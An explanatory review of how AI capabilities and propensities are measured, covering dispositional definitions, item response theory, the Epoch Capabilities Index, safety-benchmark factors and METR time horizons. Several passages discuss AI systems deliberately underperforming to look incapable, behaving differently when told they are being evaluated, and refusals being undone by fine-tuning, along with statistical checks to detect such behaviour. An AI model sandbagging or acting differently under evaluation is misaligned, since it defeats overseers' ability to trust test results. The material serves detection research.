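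Her argument is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the tension today. Casertano and colleagues did much of what she asks for by tracing shared errors through the network and removing one method at a time, and the gap grew to 7.1σ. Nobody can show that a search for unknown errors is complete, so waiting for proof that it is would mean never drawing a conclusion. The tension still depends on the ladder, falling from 7.1σ with it to 2.7σ without it. Birrer and colleagues expect new observations with the James Webb Space Telescope to halve the lensing uncertainty to 1.5%, which would make lensing a much stronger test of the ladder.

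## What claims about capability and propensity assert

AI evaluators do not agree on what "can write malware" or "tends to deceive" refers to, which makes it hard to say when such a claim is wrong. Cosmologists, by contrast, disagree about the value of the Hubble constant but agree that it is a speed divided by a distance.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are *dispositions*, the philosophical term for properties such as fragility and solubility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. Unlike an apple's colour, which anyone can see, fragility concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. On this view, "This AI system can solve hard algebra problems" is a claim about what the system would do if someone set it such problems. "This system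 rarely helps people build bombs" is a claim about what it would do if someone gave it strong reasons to help.

### From a disposition to a test

Voudouris and colleagues start from the premise that a claim about a disposition must state the conditions and the object it applies to. A claim that something is fragile, for example, needs conditions because almost anything breaks under enough force. It also needs to specify the object, because a glass in a padded box may survive a fall even though the glass itself is just as fragile. Similarly, "AI system" can mean the trained network alone, the network with its developer's instructions and safety filters, or a whole product with search and other tools, and each has different dispositions.

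The claim also needs a hypothesis about which features of the situation cause the behaviour. For a glass breaking, the main feature is the force of the blow. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how complicated the carrying is. For giving out forbidden instructions, they suggest how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether there are signs of monitoring. The hypothesis doesn't have to explain what happens inside the system, just as an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without studying its molecules.

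Finally, the tester has to measure those features independently of the results, and then vary them while keeping the system fixed. The outcome is a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π the features of the situation and θ the system's own properties. A system's arithmetic capability is then a curve that shows how its success rate falls as problems get longer. One can derive a single summary number from the curve, such as the length of the longest problem that the system still solves reliably.

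Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to taking the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight objects into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and counts how many react. Five do, so the temperature is reported as 62.5%. This number tends to be higher for hotter tea, but it depends on which objects were available, and it has no meaning for tea hotter than any of them can register. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the related point that a reported capability shouldn't change when the test's mix of easy and hard questions does. Suppose a system solves every problem of up to five steps and none that is longer. It will score 80% on a test where 80% of the problems are that short and 30% on a test where 30% are, though it can do the same things in both.

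One objection to item response theory, the exam-scoring method behind many capability scores, is that it can become circular. In its purely data-driven form, the method estimates question difficulty and system ability together, from one table of passes and failures. A question counts as difficult because systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons. The estimates can also shift when an evaluator adds other systems to the comparison, although what one system can do doesn't depend on which others took the test. The objection doesn't apply when theory comes first. Working-memory researchers, for example, can predict from theory which recall tasks people will find harder, then use a statistical model to refine the measurement.

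Some AI researchers already run the kind of test the argument requires. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) splits tasks into steps and measures success on a later step when the system is given correct answers to the earlier steps, false answers, or none. If a system can't total a photographed bill but succeeds once it is given the figures, its weakness is in reading the bill.

The argument is convincing about what a safety claim asserts, since people who ask whether a system is dangerous want to know what it would do outside the test. It is less helpful as a guide to practice. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for an AI system or what prompts it to deceive. Their own example shows how easy it is to measure a different property from the one intended. They introduce it as a propensity for honesty, but they count instances of giving forbidden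 advice, which a perfectly honest system might do. A benchmark average can also be a good measurement of something narrower, such as performance on a company's workload that has the same mix of tasks as the test.

### One set of answers, several theories

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that every evaluation contains a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Most evaluators adopt *classical test theory* by reporting an average. This theory treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. Item response theory is one alternative. Another is a *cognitive diagnostic model*, which lists separate skills, specifies which ones each question requires, and estimates how well the test-taker has mastered each. A *Bayesian network* of skills also accounts for some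 skills depending on others.

Jo and Wilson applied all four to seven small open AI systems on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and finding rhymes. They posed each question in 20 wordings. The average score across the wordings differed from the score on the original wording by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated one system's performance and overstated that of two others. On questions about causation, two systems scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but both rankings reversed with the reworded questions.

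These shifts come partly from new data, since a reworded question produces new answers. Other results depend only on the theory. One system had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its ability under item response theory was higher on the task with harder questions. The two skill-based methods also gave different estimates of social reasoning. Several systems did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only with lower estimates of their social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a skill, which accounted for much of the failure, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

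Averaging a system's scores over different wordings of a question assumes that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways to ask it. Without this assumption, the system's true score on the question is not identifiable, because a low score could come from weak ability or awkward phrasing. The assumption is hard to test because nobody can observe the full range of natural phrasings.

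The seven systems had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shifts were roughly 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat larger for graduate-level science. Those two systems are also old now, and wording may matter less for current ones. But the disagreement over social reasoning doesn't depend on how strong the systems are, because it arises from which explanations each method allows.

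Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other theories. They don't claim that one theory is correct. Checking the conclusion under other theories resembles the cosmologists' practice of refitting their data with extra parameters.

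### Two ways to claim less

An operationalist would treat "cyber capability" as only a name for the score on a particular test, without choosing a theory, so for them the score can't misrepresent anything. This is often enough for developers comparing two versions of a system during training. Jo and Wilson accept such uses as legitimate but point out that even these involve assumptions about which variation is noise.

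Operationalism excludes most of what readers want from a safety claim. An operationalist can report that a system solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks, but can't add that it would probably fail a similar forty-first task or that a better prompt would make little difference. Two tests of "cyber capability" can give opposite results without conflicting, because each test defines its own property. A developer can still write a rule in operational terms, such as "add safeguards if the system scores above 50% on this test", and anyone can check whether the score is above 50%. But the reason for choosing 50% has to be a belief about what systems with that score could do outside the test.

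Instrumentalists keep latent variables and treat them as useful summaries. If an ability estimate predicts how a system will do on new tasks, they see no need to ask what the estimate corresponds to. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed AI systems from six families towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion. They estimated the strength of each tendency on one benchmark, and the estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining propensities and capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This only partly supports instrumentalism, because the researchers had another AI system rate in advance, from written rubrics, what each question demanded, which is close to the independent measurement that Voudouris and colleagues call for.

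Instrumentalists face a problem when nobody can check the prediction. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) discusses BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. BERT relied largely on simple cues, such as how many words the statements shared, and its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which those cues suggested the wrong answer. Evaluators could discover this because a wrong answer about two sentences does no harm. They can't have a system attack a real power grid to see whether its score on practice networks predicted the outcome. For the worst harms, an instrumentalist's only reason to trust a prediction is that earlier predictions about harmless tasks were accurate.

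Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how success varies with features that harmless and dangerous tasks share, then extrapolating to the dangerous tasks. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails. But engineers trust such estimates because others have tested many specimens to failure. Evaluators have no comparable record of tested predictions about catastrophic tasks, so the extrapolation is a large assumption under the dispositional account too. The account does make the assumption easier to challenge, because a critic can name a feature that may set the dangerous task apart, such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill, and look for a safe way to test whether it matters.

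### Capability and propensity defined

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when conditions favour success. An exact claim names a kind of task, a difficulty, a required success rate r, and a set C of permitted conditions, which covers prompts, tools, time and number of tries. The system has the capability if, under at least one of those conditions,

P(success | attempt, condition) ≥ r

The word "attempt" comes from Harding and Sharadin, who hold that a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They don't use "tried" to imply a mental state. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the system was aiming at that task. They propose testing this by changing the input. If a system that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is attempting the addition, it should change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when "plus"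 replaces the plus sign. A system instructed to always output 57 also answers the original question correctly, but its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

A *propensity* is how likely an AI system is to behave in a certain way in given circumstances:

P(behaviour | circumstances)

An exact claim names the behaviour and the circumstances and, if it gives one overall rate, how often each circumstance occurs.

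Capability and propensity claims require different evidence. Success under one permitted condition is enough to show that a model has a capability. To show that it lacks one, an evaluator must rule out success under every permitted condition, including prompts nobody has thought of. A propensity claim requires rates of the behaviour across all the circumstances it covers, and a single striking transcript proves only that the rate is above zero in some circumstance.

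Voudouris and colleagues define capabilities as varying with how demanding the task is, and propensities as varying with the incentives in the situation. This distinction usually agrees with the definitions above, but some cases are harder to classify. For example, an incentive changes a system's success rate if the system reasons for longer when the user calls a question important, and is right more often as a result. Under the definitions above, the system's capability is the higher rate, since the user's remark is a favourable condition, and how often it makes the extra effort is a propensity.

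Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separate the two by shape. More capability never lowers the chance of success in their framework, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of their questions offers a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly. They therefore give each question a band of suitable propensities, with edges l and u:

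P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, θ is the system's propensity, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges. If u is infinite, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for a capability. The formula gives the chance of doing the task well, but most safety claims concern the rate of the behaviour itself. For deception or sabotage, people generally want that rate to be as low as possible.

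### One success in a thousand tries

Whether a system that succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries has the capability depends on the required success rate, and researchers choose very different ones. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) puts the threshold between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so this system is at or below it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats any rate under about 2.3% as effectively zero, because that is roughly the upper limit for a system with no successes in 128 tries. A system that succeeds once in a thousand tries would fail all 128 about 88% of the time.

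The number of tries that someone can afford matters more than the label. With independent tries, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a 0.001 probability of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. An attacker who can attempt a break-in thousands of times and see immediately which attempt worked can treat the system as capable, but someone who has to test every suggested recipe in a laboratory gets little from it.

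One success in a thousand could also be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a system that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It could produce any correct answer by accident, yet they would credit it with almost no abilities. An evaluator can therefore compare the success rate with the rate expected from guessing. One success in a thousand is no better than chance for a three-digit code, but far above chance for a working attack on a large program. Harding and Sharadin also let the required rate depend on the stakes, since for some harmful outputs people may worry if the system produces them in any situation.

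### Ceiling and floor

A system's *ceiling* is the share of tasks it solves on at least one of several tries, and its *floor* is the share it solves on every try. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an example with ten tasks and four tries at each. A system that always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four has a pass rate, floor and ceiling of 60%. Another system solves nine of the tasks at least once but solves none of them on all four tries. If 24 of its 40 tries succeed, its pass rate is also 60%, but its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero.

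*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI systems on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best systems answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and their ceiling was 100%. Their floor, which required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, averaged 86%. Across all 18 systems, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

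Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a system with a 97% chance on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one of five AI systems had got wrong in four tries, and where reviewers found the failure shocking. So the exam is good at finding weak spots, but 86% is probably too low as an estimate of consistency on everyday easy questions.

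A claim that a system could help with an attack depends on the system's best performance, while a claim that it will always refuse to help, or always stop when an operator tells it to, depends on its worst. A single-try score of 97% is little evidence of either, and a developer who quotes it to support both claims overstates the system's reliability and may understate its danger.

### Success only after fine-tuning

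Some systems fail at a task under every prompt but succeed after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples. Harding and Sharadin say that fine-tuning produces a new system, since it differs from ordinary training only in degree. On their view, the new system's success doesn't directly prove that the original had the capability. They accept it as indirect evidence when the fine-tuning took very little computation, because a small change is more likely to have brought out an ability than to have created one.

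It is hard to say how small a set of examples must be to show that a system already had a skill, because a few hundred well-chosen examples might teach a narrow skill from nothing. An evaluator could give the same examples to a system known to lack the skill. If that system also succeeds, the examples probably taught the skill.

Many safety decisions can be made without settling where a capability came from. If outsiders can download the system and train it further, the permitted conditions should include fine-tuning, and the relevant claim is "this system, plus a week of fine-tuning on data that anyone can get, does the task". If outsiders can only send it prompts, the same result matters mainly as a warning that some untried prompt might work. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the amount of fine-tuning required, which would be more informative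 than a yes or no.

### Able to, but reliably declines

Developers train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, often by using human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly lowers the chance that a system attempts a harmful task, and barely changes its chance of success if it does attempt it. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the refusals and that the right prompts get around them. On this view, the system has the capability but a low propensity to use it. When an outside filter blocks harmful answers, the network keeps its capability, but the combination of network and filter lacks it as long as the filter works.

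Suppose evaluators make 100 harmful requests, and the system refuses 90, attempts 10 and succeeds at 8. It succeeds at 8% of all the requests but 80% of those it attempts. Someone who reads the 8% as a capability score will think the system far weaker than it is. The 80% may also mislead, because the 10 requests it attempted could have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts.

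A system that no prompt could persuade to attempt a task is a harder case. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin concede that one would want to say the training had removed the ability. They mention a possible repair, which is to require that the system have a real chance of making the attempt. Under the definition above, the answer depends on the permitted conditions. The system lacks the capability if these include only prompts, but has it if they include further training that undoes the refusals. A developer who keeps the system on its own servers may care most about what it does when prompted, while one who plans to publish it has to consider what further training could make it do.

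A refusal is visible in the log, but deliberate underperformance looks like genuine failure, and Harding and Sharadin's test for an attempt would not necessarily detect it. For example, a system that always adds one to the correct sum gives answers that change with the numbers but not with the wording. The test would count these answers as real attempts, and the evaluator would conclude that the system can't add.

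## Capability scores computed from many test results

A single test can mislead for reasons specific to it, such as leaked answers or a system that deliberately gives wrong answers to arithmetic questions. Evaluators therefore often combine the results of many tests into one score. They usually use item response theory, which can compare systems that answered different questions.

### From answers to an ability

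The theory gives each AI system one number, its ability θ, and each question two numbers, its difficulty b and its discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for propensities. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Ability can in theory take any value, but Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* gives the usual range as −3 to 3.

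Take an easy question with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, and a hard one with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. For a system of ability 0, the hard question gives σ(2 × (0 − 1)) = σ(−2), or 12%. The other chances follow in the same way:

| AI system | Ability | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 1 | 88% | 50% |

One unit of ability adds 15 percentage points on the easy question and 38 on the hard one.

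Evaluators do this calculation in reverse, estimating ability from the answers they observe. Suppose a third system gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. If its ability were 0, the chance of that pattern would be 0.73 × 0.88, or 64%. The chance would be 44% for an ability of 1 and 49% for an ability of −1. The best-fitting value is about 0.05, though two answers give only a very rough estimate.

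The questions' difficulties and discriminations are also unknown, so analysts usually estimate them along with the systems' abilities. If every system answers a question correctly, analysts can't tell from the data how easy it is. If a question perfectly separates the strong systems from the weak ones, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Analysts handle both cases by adding a mild prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

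The method can also identify the most informative questions. A question's information about a system is a²P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of passing. For system B, this is 1.0 for the hard question and 0.1 for the easy one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used this measure to choose questions one at a time, updating the ability estimate after each answer. With about ten questions, they estimated scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random questions. They point out that this shows a short test can stand in for the full benchmark, but doesn't establish whether the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in real use.

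### Zero and unit are conventions

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only through their difference, θ − b, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Predictions also stay the same if the analyst first multiplies every ability and difficulty by 10 and divides every discrimination by 10. After both steps, systems A and B have abilities of 100 and 110, and the hard question has a difficulty of 110 and a discrimination of 0.2. System A's chance of answering it correctly is σ(0.2 × (100 − 110)), which is still 12%.

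No data can settle which version is right, so the zero point and the unit are not identifiable. Someone has to choose them, as Celsius and Fahrenheit did for temperature. "B is 10% more able than A" is therefore meaningless, because the percentage depends on the choice of zero point.

On an *ordinal* scale, only the order is meaningful. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. For example, a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same size as one from 70°C to 80°C. Shifting and stretching a scale preserve these comparisons, so item response theory appears to produce an interval scale. Whether it does is disputed, and the dispute affects how people interpret the best-known capability score.

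### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare AI systems whose abilities differ too much for any one benchmark to cover. For example, the first two GPT systems would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the second was much stronger. Two recent systems would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test.

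Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, and use the average score in place of a pass or a failure:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairings. The missing scores are not a problem as long as the benchmarks have systems in common. If some systems took both an easy and a hard benchmark, their results show how far apart the two are in difficulty, so systems that took only one of them can be compared.

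Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about the same. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning systems, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Systems without that training improved by 6 points a year.

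A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But its errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's systems did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's did the reverse. Lee reports a later case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a company choosing a coding assistant by general score would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

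The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any new answers. Analysts refit the index as results come in, so a system's score can change even when its own results haven't. That may be why Epoch AI's figures for GPT-6 Astra include both 166 and 169. Systems with similar scores can also be hard to rank. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

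### What a ten-point gain means

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI doesn't claim that anything else people care about increases linearly with the index.

If the logistic curve is right, ten points mean the same everywhere on the scale in the sense that each ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given question (passes divided by failures) by the same factor. The hard question from the rescaled example has difficulty 110 and discrimination 0.2. Systems at 100, 110, 120 and 130 pass it 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. The gains in percentage points are unequal, but each step multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

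Equal differences in ability scores may not represent equal steps in capability, because the same predictions can be made on a different scale. Replacing each ability θ with φ = e^θ and rewriting the formula σ(a(θ − b)) as σ(a(ln φ − b)) leaves every prediction unchanged. But systems that were evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are now at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. Steady progress on the old scale is exponential on the new one, and no test result could favour either scale.

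The equal steps on the index come more from the measurement model than from the results. The model assumes that one curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark on the old scale. If that were true, it would be a good reason to prefer the old scale to the φ scale, on which the curves would have different shapes. But there is little reason to expect the benchmarks to share one shape, because each is a mixture of questions that somebody happened to collect. Scores on multiple-choice tests start at the guessing rate, and scores on tests with wrong answer keys level off below 100%. If each benchmark may have its own rising curve, the data establish only the order of the systems.

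Construct validity is a separate problem, since even a perfect interval scale for benchmark performance might not reflect ability at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The mix of tests also changes over time. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers train their systems hard on both. If new tests of those skills are added as systems that are good at them appear, the index will rise faster partly because more of its tests measure what the systems do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The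 fourth measure gives systems five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

The best evidence for the index comes from comparing it with a separate measure. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores with the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time). Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%, so the index carries information that most individual tests lack. But the comparison can't show which scale has equal steps, because a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the time horizon is an exponential relationship with the time horizon itself.

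The argument against equal steps seems right, but many useful claims don't need equal steps. If one developer's systems reach a given level eight months after another's, the delay is eight months however anyone numbers the levels. The time it took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's doesn't depend on the numbering either. The claim that progress has doubled in speed is less secure, because renumbering the levels can turn any rising curve into a straight line.

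A ten-point gain is therefore best expressed in measures that have their own units, such as months of progress or percentage scores on named tests. Ten points is about eight and a half months of frontier progress at the recent rate, or 20 months at the rate for systems without reasoning. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 with 8% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 with 19%, so GPT-5 mini scored more than twice as high on that test with an overall score only about three points higher.

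### Why safety is not one number

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks also reflect one underlying property. Two of the four researchers are independent, and two work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They put 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks to 192 AI systems. Most of the questions were harmful requests that a system should refuse. Others were harmless requests that look harmful, or questions that test whether a system answers truthfully.

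They first fitted an item response theory model to each benchmark separately, which gave every system eight ability estimates. They then applied *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying variables that could produce the correlations between these estimates. This step used the 134 systems with a valid mark on every question.

| Number of factors | Variation explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
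| One | 47% | Poor: an error index (RMSEA) of 0.32, where 0 is perfect |
| Two | 69% | Below standard: a fit index (CFI) of 0.88, where 0.95 is the usual minimum |
| Three | 77% | Good: a CFI of 0.97 |

The middle column alone would prove little, because adding factors always explains more variation. The evidence against a single factor is that it reproduces the correlations badly. The evidence for three factors over two is weaker, because two versions of a standard test for the number of factors disagreed, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't decide conclusively between them.

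The first factor is named refusal strictness. Systems that refuse harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark also tend to refuse them on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both have a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to the first. The third, contextual harm, has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

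An average of safety benchmarks can give very different systems the same score. For example, it might combine five benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with one that rewards answering harmless ones. A system that refuses everything scores 100% on the five and zero on the sixth, and averages 83%. A system that refuses 85% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones also averages 83%. If the two kinds of benchmark count equally, the first system scores 50% and the second 80%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which system is rated "safer", and that is a value judgment that more data can't settle.

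The factors' names are less trustworthy than the finding that a single factor is not enough. When there are several factors, an analyst can replace them with mixtures of themselves, called a rotation, and reproduce the correlations equally well. For example, two factors called "strictness" and "truthfulness" could become "strict and truthful" and "strict but untruthful". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose a standard rotation that gives a readable pattern, and they describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated properties.

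The groups also correspond to the benchmarks' grading methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the grader. The two in the truthfulness group use smaller trained scoring programs, although one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is meant to test refusals. The two in the contextual harm group search the answers for set phrases. Some of what looks like a shared property may therefore come from a shared grading method. Regrading all the stored answers with one grader would help separate the two.

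### Answer patterns that do not fit

Item response theory can also help detect an AI system that is behaving oddly. In the first example, a system of ability 0 has a 64% chance of passing the easy question and failing the hard one, and a 3% chance of the reverse, although both patterns give a score of one out of two. Over hundreds of questions, a *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable the whole pattern of passes and failures is for a system of the estimated ability.

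Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on systems given a hidden instruction saying that an evaluation was under way, so they should be as cautious as possible. For some systems the instruction applied to every question, and for others it applied only to the type of harm they handled worst or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the alarm's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary systems.

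The first check caught 90% of the runs with extra caution on one type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where the caution applied throughout, because a uniformly cautious system looks like an ordinary system that refuses more. The second check, which compared the new ability estimate with an older one from the same system, flagged 84% of these uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each of the three kinds of run.

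The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common selective caution is. If 50 systems in 1,000 were selectively cautious, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of honest systems would flag 45 cautious systems and 95 honest ones. About two thirds of the flags would be false, so a flag is a reason to look again rather than a finding of deception. The cautious systems in the tests were also following a simple instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test systems trained to evade the checks, and a system that failed questions in a plausible order would produce a normal pattern of results.

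### Which measurement model predicts best

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains how a strong general factor could come from differences in size among AI systems rather than from something like general intelligence. Larger systems do better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests rise and fall together. This would produce a general factor even if, among systems of the same size, skill at logic did not predict skill with language.

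Kearns compared three measurement models on results from a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis explains scores by hidden capabilities plus measurement error and leaves out model size. An *observational scaling law* compresses the scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict other scores, but does not account for measurement error. In Kearns's own *structured capabilities* model, size influences capabilities, which then influence scores, with measurement error.

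The structured version fitted better than factor analysis on indices that penalise complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling law did. Including model size and allowing for error both seem to help.

General ability can be real even if model size is one of its causes, just as skill at the piano is real although practice produces it. The Epoch index also can't be measuring only scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 of their units a year even if training compute were held fixed, compared with 0.55 in total. Their range for the 0.3 estimate is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, but excludes zero.

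*General scales*, set out in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, change a different part of the measurement model. Raters score each question in advance on what it demands, such as how much knowledge or reasoning it takes. Difficulty no longer depends on which systems fail, so the method avoids the circularity that item response theory is accused of. The ratings can also be used to predict performance on a question that no system has tried. The equal-steps problem remains, however, because somebody has to decide that the step from level 2 to level 3 of a rubric is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

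Kearns's comparison did not include general scales, so it can't show which of the two approaches predicts better. The approaches also predict somewhat different things, since Kearns worked with scores on whole tasks, while demand ratings apply to single questions.

Even if one measurement model clearly predicts best, its latent variables may not be the real ones, because rotated factors and relabelled abilities predict exactly the same results. Good predictions on unseen tasks show only that the model has captured a stable pattern rather than memorised the old scores. Deliberately changing a system would be a harder test of whether a latent variable is real. If refusal strictness is a real property, training a system to refuse more on HarmBench should also raise its refusals on SORRY-Bench, lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard and leave its truthfulness roughly unchanged.

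## The time horizon under different measurement models

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time, a natural unit that the Epoch index lacks. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of these values with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, and points out that the chart plots a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement. METR publishes its raw results and code, which has allowed several outsiders to refit the data under other assumptions.

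### From human hours to a horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

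The AI system then tries each task several times, and a program marks each try as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate for each AI system. This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

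t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. At a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying that by 12 hours gives the 80% horizon. These values are close to METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system from early 2026.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, but that figure is not credible. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the designers of the measure, estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in every band of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could pass 99% of them and every 99% horizon would be zero. He also warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. Because the formula has only two numbers to fit, better results on very long tasks can lower the 80%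 horizon.

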